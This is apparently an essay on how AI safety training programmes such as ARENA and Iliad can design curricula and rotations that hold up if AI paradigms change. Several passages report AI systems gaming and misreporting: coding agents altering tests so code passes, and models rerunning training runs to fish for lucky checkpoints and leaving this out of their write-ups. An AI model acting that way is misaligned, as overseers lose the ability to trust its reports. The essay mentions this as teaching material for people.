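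A more convincing experiment measured the later learning itself. Some college students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic experiments on memory, while others summarised a textbook chapter about the same experiments. Both groups then heard the same lecture. Those who had worked with the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group, which analysed the data twice but heard no lecture, did very poorly. The exercise was of little direct use, but it helped students learn far more from the lecture, a benefit the researchers would have missed if they had tested the exercise alone.

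Studies of software learning are closer to the case of tooling. Singley and Anderson studied people who already knew one text editor as they learned another, and found that the earlier experience helped much more on the second day than on the first. Sander and Richard found that people who had learned how a word processor is organised picked up new ones faster than people who had learned only the steps, though teaching the concepts usually takes longer. The first group gained general understanding and skill with a tool from the same lessons, so a programme might get some of the benefit of teaching fundamentals by changing how it teaches its present tools, without setting aside time for separate theory lessons.

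But all these experiments tested learning within a subject. A second text editor is much like the first, and a lecture on memory is closely related to data about memory. Bransford and Schwartz show that the usual tests can miss real benefits, but not that those benefits would extend to a new paradigm. If they do, a few weeks of observation after the change would reveal more than a test on the first day.

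### How far this applies to safety researchers

The reversal that Hanushek and colleagues found takes more than thirty years. If useful human work in AI safety lasts only fourteen years, the same rate of change would reduce the early vocational advantage from 6.9 points to about 4. Over three years, the advantage would barely change. Pay favours general education sooner, from about age 30 in the German data, but a trainee with only three years to work would still usually do better to learn today's tools. These rates come from ordinary economic change, so they are a better guide to gradual change in AI safety work than to a paradigm change, which could make a speciality obsolete all at once.

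Safety researchers are also highly selected. Hanushek and colleagues found much the same pattern at every level of literacy, but their test of basic adult skills can't distinguish among people who would nearly all score near the top. Deming and Noray's results for able graduates may be more relevant. Among people one standard deviation above average on an aptitude test, science and engineering graduates had a clear lead in pay at age 23 that was gone by 34, though this estimate is imprecise. Able people have more accumulated skill to lose when a field changes, but they should also replace it faster, as the Flash programmers did. If the second effect is larger, protecting them against a change is worth less than it is for most workers.

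The economists compare people who spent years in different kinds of schooling, while an AI safety fellowship lasts about ten or twelve weeks and often takes people who already have a general education from studying mathematics or computer science at university. A week of statistics will help someone who never learned to design an experiment, but it may add almost nothing for someone with a doctorate in physics. A trainee's own gaps probably matter more than the balance of general and specialised training that suits the average person.

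Pay is a poor measure of what a researcher contributes to safety. An engineer who leaves safety work to improve a company's products may earn more, and one who studies a neglected kind of system may earn little until that kind of system becomes important. Research output is a closer measure, although even a widely cited paper may do nothing to make AI safer. Other studies have used research output to estimate the pivot penalty (the fall in a researcher's impact as they move further from their earlier work) and to follow specialist mathematicians.

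## Choosing and revising the curriculum

Researchers gain much of their general understanding by working with particular tools, so a designer can't protect a course from a change of paradigm just by replacing the tools with theory. The designer has to go through the syllabus day by day and check what trainees could still do with their training if AI worked differently.

### How to audit a syllabus

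The audit has four steps:

1. List the teaching units, each about a day long.
2. Write down what has to be true of AI systems for each unit to be useful.
3. Suppose that one of those things stops being true, and ask what trainees could still do with what they learned.
4. Decide whether to cut the unit, keep it or reframe it, which means teaching the same idea in a way that depends less on one kind of system.

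The units should be small because a single week often mixes material that would stay useful for very different lengths of time. ARENA's reinforcement learning week covers the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it, and which apply to anything that learns to act over time. The same week covers how to fine-tune a language model on human feedback, a method specific to one kind of model.

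For the second step, Gauthier's list of assumptions is a good start, because people rarely notice an assumption that has held for their whole career. For example, a day on testing language models usually depends on the first item, that developers finish training a system before they deploy it. If a model keeps learning after its release, people are no longer using the model that passed the test.

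A simple score makes the third step easier to argue about. A day gets 1 if trainees could use what they learned on the new system mostly as is, ½ if the idea would survive but they would have to relearn the method, and 0 if it would only be of historical interest. The scorer should name a task that the trainee could carry out, because otherwise almost any unit can get a good score for teaching people "how to think about models".

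In the fourth step, a unit must be useful to safety research as well as durable. A course in Latin, for example, would score 1 for durability but wouldn't help trainees do safety research. It also matters how easily trainees could learn the material later without a teacher. ARENA asked its May and June 2026 participants how long each week's content would have taken them to learn alone. On average, they estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, 2.6 for the basics of neural networks, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, and 1.3 for language-model evaluations. These are guesses made in hindsight by people who had liked the course, but they suggest that a trainee who misses a day on evaluations can make it up fairly easily.

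### What ARENA and the Iliad Intensive teach

Early in 2026, ARENA published eight new sets of exercises, most of them for a chapter called Alignment Science, in which participants reproduce recent experiments on language models. In one set, they examine models that resist being shut down, and vary the test to see whether the model is misbehaving or just confused. In another, they build an AI investigator that questions a second model to look for bad behaviour. ARENA recommends its transformer lesson as a prerequisite for all eight sets. Transformers were already the largest topic, and by August the published exercises included 12 sets on transformers and their internals, against five on reinforcement learning and five on evaluations, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026).

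A new architecture would undermine a large part of the course at once, but some exercises would be affected less than others. The shutdown exercise is mostly about ruling out innocent explanations, which a trainee could do with any system that takes instructions. Building a transformer from scratch would be much less useful.

The Iliad Intensive is a month-long course that began in April 2026. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, tells applicants to expect "more math and less coding" than at ARENA. It looks mainly for people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and accepted 16 of the 40 applicants for the April course. Iliad has since opened applications for four more courses in London and Berkeley, and selects applicants by "estimated mathematical strength" (Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) gives the dates).

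The April course had 20 modules, one per day, grouped into five clusters, and Iliad has published the materials. The cluster on learning starts with the requirements that any learning machine must be able to represent the truth, tell it from noise with limited data, and find the answer in a reasonable time. The cluster on agency includes proofs about ideal agents and several theories of rational choice. The last cluster covers safety guarantees and their limits. Participants study debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a person needs to check only small steps, and steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. They also work through an example in which strict mathematical proofs about the behaviour of even a simple network are too pessimistic to be informative.

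Much of this mathematics is not safe from a change of paradigm. Four of the five days on learning are about deep learning specifically. One of them covers how gradient descent tends to steer a network towards simple solutions, and little of that day would still apply if developers stopped using gradient descent. Iliad chose this focus because, in its view, the first systems with general human-level intelligence look increasingly likely to come from deep learning. That may well be right, but the choice is a bet on the present paradigm, much like ARENA's. A proof, like software, can assume a network trained by gradient descent, so whether a unit belongs to the fundamentals depends on what its theorems assume.

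Other modules are more robust. On one day, participants work out what a system would have to represent internally to predict a sequence of data almost perfectly. They do this before looking at any network, then examine evidence that transformers contain such representations. A new architecture would make the evidence out of date, but the derivation would still hold. The module is a good template for reframing because it starts with the general claim and uses the transformer as an example.

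The days on ideal agents would stay relevant after nearly any change of paradigm, but trainees have more trouble finding out when they've gone wrong. A participant at ARENA who makes a mistake in building a transformer will usually see nonsense on the screen within minutes. Iliad introduces the days on ideal agents with the argument that an agent which reliably avoids wasting its resources must behave as if it had consistent preferences and a utility function. People have disagreed about this for years, and a commenter on the published materials objected to it, linking to an earlier post of their own that disputes it.

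Iliad fits its introduction to machine-learning engineering into a single day, covering how to train a network, how to rent computing power and the whole life of a language model. ARENA spends most of two weeks on similar material. An Iliad participant who then joined an empirical stream would probably need some weeks to catch up, unless they could already program well. Iliad also concedes that its teaching was uneven in April and that its choice of topics didn't convince everyone. It published selected testimonials, while ARENA publishes participants' ratings of their own skills before and after the course, so it is harder to judge how much Iliad's participants learned.

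ARENA leaves out nearly all of the general theory, so its participants would have to learn about ideal agents, learning theory and the formal side of debate elsewhere. Neither course spends a day on statistics or experimental design, although these would stay useful through more changes of paradigm than almost anything either course teaches. Iliad lists probability and statistics among its prerequisites. Some of ARENA's May participants asked for more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including baselines and statistical significance.

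### A worked example with 20 teaching days

An imaginary course, closer to ARENA than to Iliad, has six days on transformer internals and interpretability software, five on language-model evaluations, four on reinforcement learning, three on statistics and experimental design, and two on threat models. Threat models are accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm.

The scores cover three possible changes. In the first, a new network architecture replaces the transformer, but developers still train it by gradient descent and people still give it instructions in text. In the second, models keep learning after release. In the third, developers stop using gradient descent. The scores for this change are based on the assumption that a different kind of network comes with the new method. The table gives the total score for each group of days.

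| Teaching days | New architecture | Learning after release | No gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a transformer (2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tracing circuits with software (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probing and steering a network (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language-model evaluations (5) | 5 | 2½ | 2½ |
| Reinforcement learning theory (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training on human feedback (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Statistics and experimental design (3) | 3 | 2½ | 3 |
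| Threat models (2) | 2 | 1½ | 1½ |
| **Total (20)** | **15** | **13½** | **10** |

The software for tracing circuits, which are small groups of a network's components that together carry out a particular computation, is designed to find the parts of a transformer, so it gets 0 if a new architecture replaces those parts. It gets ½ a day if models keep learning, because a circuit might disappear within days of being found. Probing means training a simple classifier to read information from a network's internal activity, and steering means altering that activity to change what the network does. Both ideas could apply to other networks, though trainees would have to work out how. Evaluations keep their full value under a new architecture because they test behaviour from the outside. Even statistics loses half a day under continued learning, since many standard tests assume that what they measure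 stays the same.

A revised curriculum could take one day from building a transformer, two from tracing circuits and one from evaluations. Three of these four days would go to experimental design, including how to study a system that changes during the experiment, and each scores 1 in every column. The fourth would go to general learning theory, which scores 1 under a new architecture and 1 without gradient descent, but ½ under continued learning, because the standard theory assumes that the source of data doesn't change.

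| Version of the course | New architecture | Learning after release | No gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 13½ | 10 |
| Four days moved | 18 | 14½ | 13½ |
| Four days moved, two reframed | 18 | 15½ | 13½ |

Moving the days gains three days' worth of surviving skill if the architecture changes, three and a half if gradient descent is no longer used, and only one if models keep learning. The last result is a little disappointing, since continued learning is a form of drift, and drift appears to be more common than replacement.

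Reframing works better for continued learning. Suppose that in two of the four remaining days on evaluations, instructors update the model halfway through and ask trainees which earlier results still hold. The software and time stay the same, but those two days now score 1 instead of ½ under continued learning. This adds as much to that column as moving four days did.

Trainees who go on to work with today's models would lose out, because they would finish the course without having traced a circuit. ARENA's May participants raised their confidence in that skill from 4.3 to 7.9 out of ten. If that cohort's ratios of self-study to teaching time apply here, a trainee who needed all the cut material would spend about 8½ days learning it alone (2.4 days for each of the three days on transformers and 1.3 for the day on evaluations). Most wouldn't need all of it, but someone who joins an interpretability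 stream would need most of it in the first fortnight, when a mentor is deciding how much to trust them.

These scores are judgements, and reasonable people will differ by half a point on many of the days. If a second scorer thought evaluations would keep their full value without gradient descent, the original course's total would rise from 10 to 12½ and the revised course's from 13½ to 15½, so the gain would shrink only from 3½ days to 3. The comparison between two versions of a course is therefore more reliable than either total. It still makes sense for two people to score separately, and for one of them not to teach the unit, since instructors tend to think well of what they teach.

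### The case for teaching with today's tools

A designer who stopped at those tables could cut too much. Tools give trainees something to practise on, and most people learn a technical skill by practising with quick feedback. The May cohort at ARENA rated its confidence in building one standard kind of reinforcement learning agent at 2.9 before the course and 7.6 afterwards. One participant, who had spent a day building GPT-2 (an early language model) from scratch, felt they had learned "months of work in just a few hours". Self-ratings tend to make a course look better than it is, but a day of lectures on learning theory would probably not get that reaction.

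Ease of practice also partly explains why early versions of ARENA spent so much time on interpretability. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) explained in *ARENA 2.0* that the subject has good feedback loops and many open problems, and that beginners can work on it without much prior knowledge or computing power. It filled eight of the 24 teaching days that year, which they already thought was too much. They also suspected that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much material on it. A convenient subject can attract more people than its importance justifies, and a change of paradigm would then affect them all at once.

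Learning the tools also helps people get jobs, because most employers in the field want someone who can run experiments on current models. There is little direct evidence of this from courses. Six of ARENA's 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up when they finished in June, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and two of those openings came about because the applicants were at ARENA.

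The best argument for teaching tools is that instructors can teach fundamentals through them. ARENA's new material includes a steering experiment that fails, and participants have to find out why. They use current software on a current model, but they practise explaining an unexpected result. This fits the evidence that people who understand how one word processor is organised learn the next one faster. Instructors can also use more than one kind of system. Iliad's day on interpretability begins with early work on image-recognition networks and then turns to transformers, so participants can see which methods carried over when researchers last changed the kind of network they studied. An exercise that would make sense on both kinds of network probably doesn't depend on the specifics of either.

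Part of the case for tools has weakened. ARENA used to advise people to do its exercises without an AI coding assistant. Its founder, Callum McDougall, now leans towards letting more people use language models to get through the material faster, and having them complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He defends the exercises on the grounds that they put ideas in a sensible order, explain where each fits in the field, and make people sceptical. AI agents write decent code on the first pass, but when told to improve it they may alter the tests so that the code passes, and someone has to notice. So a designer who wants to cut days could start with those that trainees spend mainly typing out code an AI would now write for them.

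### Teaching research taste

Most programmes don't set aside time for research taste and expect fellows to absorb it from their mentors. AI is now good enough at parts of research that a programme can be more specific about which kinds of judgement people still need.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark gives a model a problem and measures how well it designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from them. A separate coding agent runs the experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks typical of AI research, and used the best expert's attempt at each task as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning that its experiments needed less than half as much compute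 to reach the same score. The uncertainty is wide (from 1.15 to 4.37 times), but even the low end is above the best humans.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than the scholar had, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own work, which is closer to a safety researcher's day-to-day job. The October version used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders marked the models against the standards Epoch sets for its employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top two models scored 65%. The models did better at clearly defined tasks,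 such as coding, than at open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee.

The most instructive failure is from October, when GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing in a pilot experiment. 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a careful person would have wondered why so many answers were blank.

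In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique. When they made little progress, the models reran almost identical training runs until a useless method looked better by chance. One model privately described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, while the other left them out.

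A programme can use failures like these as teaching material. Instructors could give trainees GPT-6 Astra's results, including the blank answers, and ask what the experiment shows. They could also have trainees choose one of several AI-written research proposals to fund, defend the choice, and compare it with an experienced mentor's. These exercises take an afternoon, and mentors can reuse them with later AI systems. Nobody has shown that they improve taste, so a programme should treat them as an experiment. But they look more promising than extra practice at designing experiments for a question someone else has set, which AI already does well.

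The weaknesses may not last. Epoch has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model can usually do it in one try. By Sherburn's efficiency measure, models' experimental taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores show no such acceleration and double about every 15 months. A designer could add a column to the audit for how much of each unit AI can already do, and would need to update it for every cohort.

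### Revising the course between cohorts

ARENA's course shows roughly what regular revision involves. Its staff warn that methods in AI safety can go from state of the art to obsolete "within a matter of months". The January 2026 course had much the same structure as the one before it, but by May ARENA had added exercises on interpretability, reinforcement learning and AI control, which is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. ARENA also said it hoped to hire someone full-time in 2026 to keep the material current.

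The timetable didn't grow with the material. Interpretability still had one week in May, and some participants said that they and others had got only about halfway through it. Both cohorts rated their initial skill in the subject at 3.7 out of ten, but the January group finished at 7.0 and the May group at 6.3. The May group included more doctoral students from outside AI safety, which may explain the difference, but the crowded timetable could also have contributed. Adding a topic is much easier than removing one, because the person who wrote the old exercises is usually present when the curriculum is revised. A programme could require that every new day replace an existing one.

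For its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS replaced Alignment 201, a ready-made course of readings on alignment research, with its own discussion groups on AI safety strategy. Each discussion centred on a disputed question, such as how hard alignment is likely to be. People will still be asking that question after a change of paradigm, and an organiser can change the readings without redesigning the course. The discussion groups probably give fellows less technical breadth, since a fellow can argue about strategy for weeks without learning a method from another subfield.

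Technical courses can use questions in the same way. In one week of its course, the MIT student group MAIA expects students to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. The readings date from 2022 to 2026 and include a well-known argument against the usefulness of interpretability. A student who can state both cases knows what the method depends on, and identifying this is the second step of the trainee's audit.

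Revision is easier when the units are independent. ARENA's five Alignment Science sets have no strict order, so staff can drop one without rewriting the rest. Iliad's modules each take a day and have their own prerequisites and learning outcomes, and Iliad plans to add, remove and change them as it goes. The work is still considerable, and about 20 people contributed to the April materials. Once a syllabus is public, other teachers adopt it as well, and an author who revises a module can't control which version they use. The Iliad curriculum is already suggested reading for Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto.

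A designer can spot a stale syllabus before the paradigm changes. Old product names are the easiest sign. ARENA's call for applications to its January 2026 course still offered lessons in "using GPT-3 and 4" to study more efficiently, years after better models had replaced them. Such references are harmless in themselves, but they show that nobody has reread the page. It is more serious if trainees spend their time repairing outdated software, or could have learned a unit nearly as fast alone. ARENA's evaluations week is close to having the second problem, since the estimated time needed to learn its material alone fell from 1.6 weeks in January to 1.3 in May. Trainees' doubts are also worth recording. One of the May participants asked whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability now that the industry's priorities were shifting.

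None of these signs would reveal that a course is fragile. An up-to-date syllabus can still depend entirely on transformers, and each revision based on the latest papers may tie it more closely to the present paradigm. Programmes therefore need the audit, perhaps once a year, as well as the updates.

Revising the curriculum also comes too late for people who have already finished the course. ARENA ran three courses in 2026. If Byrnes is right that there would be at most two years to adapt, ARENA could teach a new syllabus to about six cohorts at that rate. The hundreds of people trained under the old one would have to rely on whatever range of experience they already had.

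## Moving trainees between research agendas

A programme can widen trainees' experience through planned rotation, in which each trainee works on two or more agendas. It can do this in at least three ways. With short sampling, trainees spend a few days or weeks on each of several agendas before choosing one for their main project. With equal rotations, they divide the whole programme between projects of the same length. With a planned switch, they complete one full project and then begin another on a different agenda.

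Parts of these designs already exist. ARENA's participants spend a week or so on each of several subjects, which is a kind of short sampling, although they mostly do exercises instead of original research. Each MATS fellow has a single stream, but the start of the extension would be a natural point for a planned switch.

A programme might rotate trainees between agendas to match each with a suitable mentor and subject, or in the hope that people who have changed agenda once will find it easier to change again if the paradigm changes. A rotation could easily achieve one of these aims and not the other.

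### Rotations in science doctorates

In biology and other laboratory sciences, many doctoral students do rotations, working briefly in several laboratories before they settle in one. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *Timeline for Degree Completion for Basic Science PhD Students* puts three rotations in the first year of a five- or six-year degree. Student and mentor each write an evaluation after every rotation. Georgetown University's *Research Rotations* lists three goals: to find a thesis adviser, to learn methods and topics that might lead to a thesis, and to see a range of approaches to science. Georgetown doesn't expect students to finish a project during a rotation.

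Only the last of Georgetown's goals resembles a hedge. The others are about matching, as is most of the research. *Finding a Fit*, a study of how biology students choose a laboratory, draws on the same team's earlier work, which found that a poor match with the supervisor and laboratory was a key reason some students left their doctorates within two years. According to *Choosing to succeed?*, students who have a say in choosing their supervisor are more satisfied and make more progress, though students who are already doing well may also get more of a say. Maher, Wofford and colleagues (2019) asked first- and second-year students what rotating was like for *Doctoral student experiences in biological sciences laboratory rotations*. The students described research topics as well as worries about funding and the social life of each laboratory. A trainee can't learn much about funding or social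 life from a mentor's papers.

Hardly anyone has measured whether rotations work. *Examining Black and Latinx STEM graduate students' laboratory rotation experiences* (Bryson, Kowalske and colleagues, 2024) describes them as "largely unexplored" in the academic literature, and *(Re)Shaping the Socialization of Scientific Labs* (Wofford and Blaney) calls them "not well understood". There is some reason to think that rotations help students choose a laboratory, but this research doesn't address whether people who rotated find it easier to change fields ten years later.

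The doctoral model is also hard to fit into a fellowship. If rotations take up one year in five or six, the same share of a ten-week fellowship is about two weeks, enough for two one-week samples. But a week is much shorter than any of these rotations. *The 2025 ISCB Overton Prize Award*, a profile of the computational biologist James Zou, reports that prospective students in his group first spend two to three months on a small project. Under the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *Rotation Guidelines*, mentors and students start discussing in the third week whether the student might join the laboratory, and the answer can still be "maybe". By these standards, a ten-week fellowship is about as long as one rotation, and the long project begins with the extension.

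### How much researchers lose when they change direction

The best evidence on the cost of moving comes from Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They measured how far each new paper departs from its author's recent work by comparing the journals that each cites. If p lists how often the author's papers from the previous three years cite each journal, and n lists the same for the new paper, then

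pivot size = 1 − (p · n) / (|p| × |n|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It is 1 when the lists contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 when they share no journals. Suppose someone's recent papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites journal B 20 times and journal C 15 times. The pivot size is then 1 − (40 × 20) / (50 × 25), or 0.36.

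Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One had been studying a related coronavirus in camels, and scored 0.18. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza, and scored 0.51. The third had modelled patterns of urban crime before writing about forecasting the spread of the disease, and scored 0.95.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, the hit rate was 7.4% for the smallest pivots and 2.2% for the largest. This decline, which they call the pivot penalty, appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields they could test, and in most fields it has grown over time. Papers with large pivots are also harder to publish. Of about a million preprints posted between 2015 and 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were later published, compared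 with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

Some of this gap comes from differences between researchers who pivot and those who don't. Researchers who move around a lot may write less influential papers wherever they work, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. For papers from 2005 to 2010, a straight-line estimate of the difference between no pivot and a complete one is 7.5 percentage points across all researchers and 4.1 points within one researcher's own work. The difference was 3.1 points when they compared only papers that the same person had published in the same journal. Much of the overall gap is therefore not caused by moving, but moving still reduces a paper's influence by a sizeable amount.

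The measure fits AI safety rather poorly. It tracks journals rather than skills. The crime modeller had already published on how viruses spread through networks, so some of the mathematics presumably carried over despite the score of 0.95. A safety researcher who applied good experimental habits to a new kind of AI could also look like an extreme pivoter. The database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so computer scientists, who publish heavily in proceedings, can seem to move when they haven't. The three largest fields without the penalty are all small branches of computing, although the larger branches show it as usual.

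### When researchers have no choice

Most pivots are voluntary, whereas a change of paradigm would force people to move. Hill and colleagues found a close equivalent in retractions, since researchers who had been building on a retracted paper may have to look for something else to work on. Hill and colleagues identified 18,505 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers at least twice before its retraction but had not written it. They compared these researchers with others who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

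After the retraction, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. If the extra pivoting caused the entire fall, a complete pivot would lower the hit rate by 0.7 / 0.037, or about 19 percentage points. That can't be right, since very few researchers have a hit rate as high as 19%. The retraction probably harmed them in other ways too, for example by casting doubt on their own earlier papers. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the penalty falls only on researchers who choose to change topics. Hill and colleagues got a similar but noisier result from 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited psychology findings that later failed to replicate.

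COVID-19 drew scientists to a new subject rather than driving them away from an old one. They published about 95,500 papers on it in 2020. These papers hadn't had time to gather citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. The penalty appeared again, but less consistently. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 90% for other papers from 2020. Some of that difference may be noise, because many fields produced only a few dozen COVID-19 papers.

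The researchers who moved to COVID-19 worked in teams 28% larger than usual for their fields, and they worked with new co-authors to an unusual degree. Larger teams and new co-authors were both associated with higher impact, but the penalty for moving persisted regardless of team size or whether the co-authors were new. This suggests that a safety programme could help trainees after a change by introducing them to people in other agendas, although introductions wouldn't remove the penalty.

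Citations are also a poor measure of how useful a paper is in an emergency. A mediocre early paper on a dangerous new kind of AI could do more good than an excellent one on a kind that developers have abandoned. The pivot penalty is an estimate of how much worse people's work becomes when they move, and it doesn't measure whether they should have stayed.

### Do beginners pay less?

Trainees seem to lose by moving too, even though they have less expertise and reputation to leave behind than professors do. Hill and colleagues grouped papers from 2010 by the length of their authors' careers, again comparing each researcher's papers with one another. A complete pivot lowered the hit rate by 5.0 points in the first three years after a researcher's first publication, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points after that. The margins of error overlap, and in another version of the analysis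 the penalty grows slightly with experience, so there is no good evidence that beginners lose more than others.

These beginners, however, had each published five papers in the previous three years, which many fellowship applicants have not. Doctoral applicants are a better comparison. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers 171,347 applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their last degree.

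After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about the same effect as a fall of 0.06 in an applicant's grade average. Among students who enrolled, the average pivoter was 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than a student who had stayed in the same field. Yet pivoters published about as much as students who had stayed and were cited about as often.

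Changing fields at this stage therefore seems to delay students more than it worsens their research, which fits the intuition that people who move early mainly need to catch up. But Xiang and colleagues make no causal claim about what happened after enrolment, because people who change fields may differ in other ways, such as being less attached to any one discipline. The admissions committee had also already rejected the applicants it thought least likely to cope. And a doctoral student has years to catch up, whereas a fellow has ten or twelve weeks.

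Frequent moves may be worse than a single one. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first twelve years of their careers and more later on. This doesn't show that early switching does harm, since young scientists whose work is going badly have a good reason to try something else.

### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

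A trainee who moved between research agendas would start out with broader experience but less depth than one who stayed on a single agenda. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili examined whether generalists or specialists do better when a field starts to move faster.

The end of Soviet restrictions on mathematicians created a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had gone further in some subfields than in others, but their government stopped them from publishing abroad and rarely let them travel, so most of their results were unknown elsewhere until around 1990, when they came out all at once. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet scientists had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

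Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. They measured each person's breadth before the collapse as

breadth = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²)

where each s is the share of the person's papers in one of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0 and counts as a specialist. Generalists were the broadest 10%, with scores above 0.290. A mathematician who divided ten papers evenly between two subfields would score 0.293, and so would just qualify. That is a much milder kind of generalist than the word suggests, and not far from what equal rotations between two agendas would produce.

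In the slower-moving subfields, which the Soviet results affected least, specialists' output (counting both papers and their citations) fell by about 22% relative to generalists' after 1989. In the fast-moving subfields, which the results affected most, the change was 83% more favorable to specialists, giving them a net gain of about 43% over generalists (0.78 × 1.83). The difference between subfields came mostly from generalists, whose output was 37% lower in the fast-moving subfields than in the slower ones, while specialists' output was 16% higher.

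Teodoridis and colleagues think specialists could see more quickly which new results mattered and which old problems those results might solve, while generalists had several subfields to keep up with. Specialists in the fast-moving subfields gained collaborators and generalists lost them, which suggests that other mathematicians noticed the difference. Competition for jobs from Soviet emigrants doesn't seem to explain the pattern, which also holds in Japan, where there is no record of Soviet mathematicians settling.

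Specialists did better in this fast-changing field, contrary to the usual argument that rapid change rewards people who know a little of everything. This complicates the case for using breadth as a hedge. Safety research on language models is also changing quickly, so while the paradigm lasts, rotating trainees equally among agendas would probably leave them less able to use the latest results than colleagues who stayed with one.

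A change of AI paradigm would be different, though, because the Soviet results added to mathematics without taking anything away. Every theorem that a specialist in integral equations knew in 1988 was still true in 1992, and there were more theorems to combine it with. If developers dropped the transformer, a specialist in tracing its circuits could not count on their knowledge applying to the new models. Teodoridis and colleagues similarly note that in a scientific revolution, specialists' habits and problem-solving skills may give them no advantage over generalists, and that specialists may even resist the change. They offer this as a caveat, and their data contain no revolution that could test it.

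Drift could help or hurt researchers, depending on their speciality. When models began to write out their reasoning, people who already studied language models had something new to examine and could still use most of what they knew. For them it was much like the Soviet influx. If that reasoning became unreadable, specialists in chain-of-thought monitoring would lose their subject, while people who test models' behaviour from the outside might be barely affected.

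### Would an early move make a later one cheaper?

Rotating between agendas certainly sets a trainee back now. It is a good hedge only if it also makes a later, forced move set them back less. Neither Hill and colleagues nor Teodoridis and colleagues tested whether it does.

Practice at entering an unfamiliar line of research might make the next move easier, just as people who have learned one piece of software often learn the next one faster. Rotation would also give trainees a second mentor, in another agenda, who could vouch for them. In the doctoral applications, having a recommender from the new field cut the admissions penalty by about three-quarters, although this estimate is not statistically significant on Xiang and colleagues' main measure.

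Rotation might also keep people from relying on familiar methods out of habit. Teodoridis and colleagues describe a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. The participants then got puzzles that also had a much simpler solution. None of those who had done the full set without a warning found it, but over 60% of those whom Luchins had warned to be careful did. For a training programme, the warning may be more interesting than the experiment's usual lesson about the dangers of expertise, because it took almost no effort. Measuring water is very different from research, but it would be sensible to try simply teaching trainees what their methods assume before rotating everyone.

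The main reason for doubt is that researchers who move seem to be set back largely by leaving behind their knowledge of a particular area, and five weeks in a second agenda won't teach a trainee about a third. If AI changes in a way nobody expected, the new work may be equally far from both agendas the trainee tried. Hill and colleagues could probably learn something about this from data they already have, by checking whether researchers who had moved around before a retraction lost less after it. Until somebody does this, I'd put the chance that a brief rotation noticeably reduces the setback from a later pivot at well under half.

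The choice of agendas probably matters more than the number. A trainee who moves from one transformer interpretability stream to another gets a second mentor but hardly any protection, because the same paradigm change would make both sets of skills obsolete. Rotation is a hedge only if the second agenda rests on different assumptions from the first, which a designer can check with the same audit used for a syllabus. Someone who studies transformer circuits might move to learning theory, or to evaluations that don't look inside the model. Agendas that share few assumptions also tend to share few methods, so the moves that protect trainees best also take the longest to get started on.

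### Fitting a move into ten weeks

Starting a new project takes up a much larger share of a fellowship than of a doctorate. Suppose a fellowship lasts ten weeks and each new project needs two weeks of reading, setting up software and agreeing on a question before useful research begins. A fellow with one project has eight productive weeks. A fellow with two five-week projects has three productive weeks on each, or six in all. A fellow who samples two agendas for a week each and then spends eight weeks on a main project also has six, but they are consecutive.

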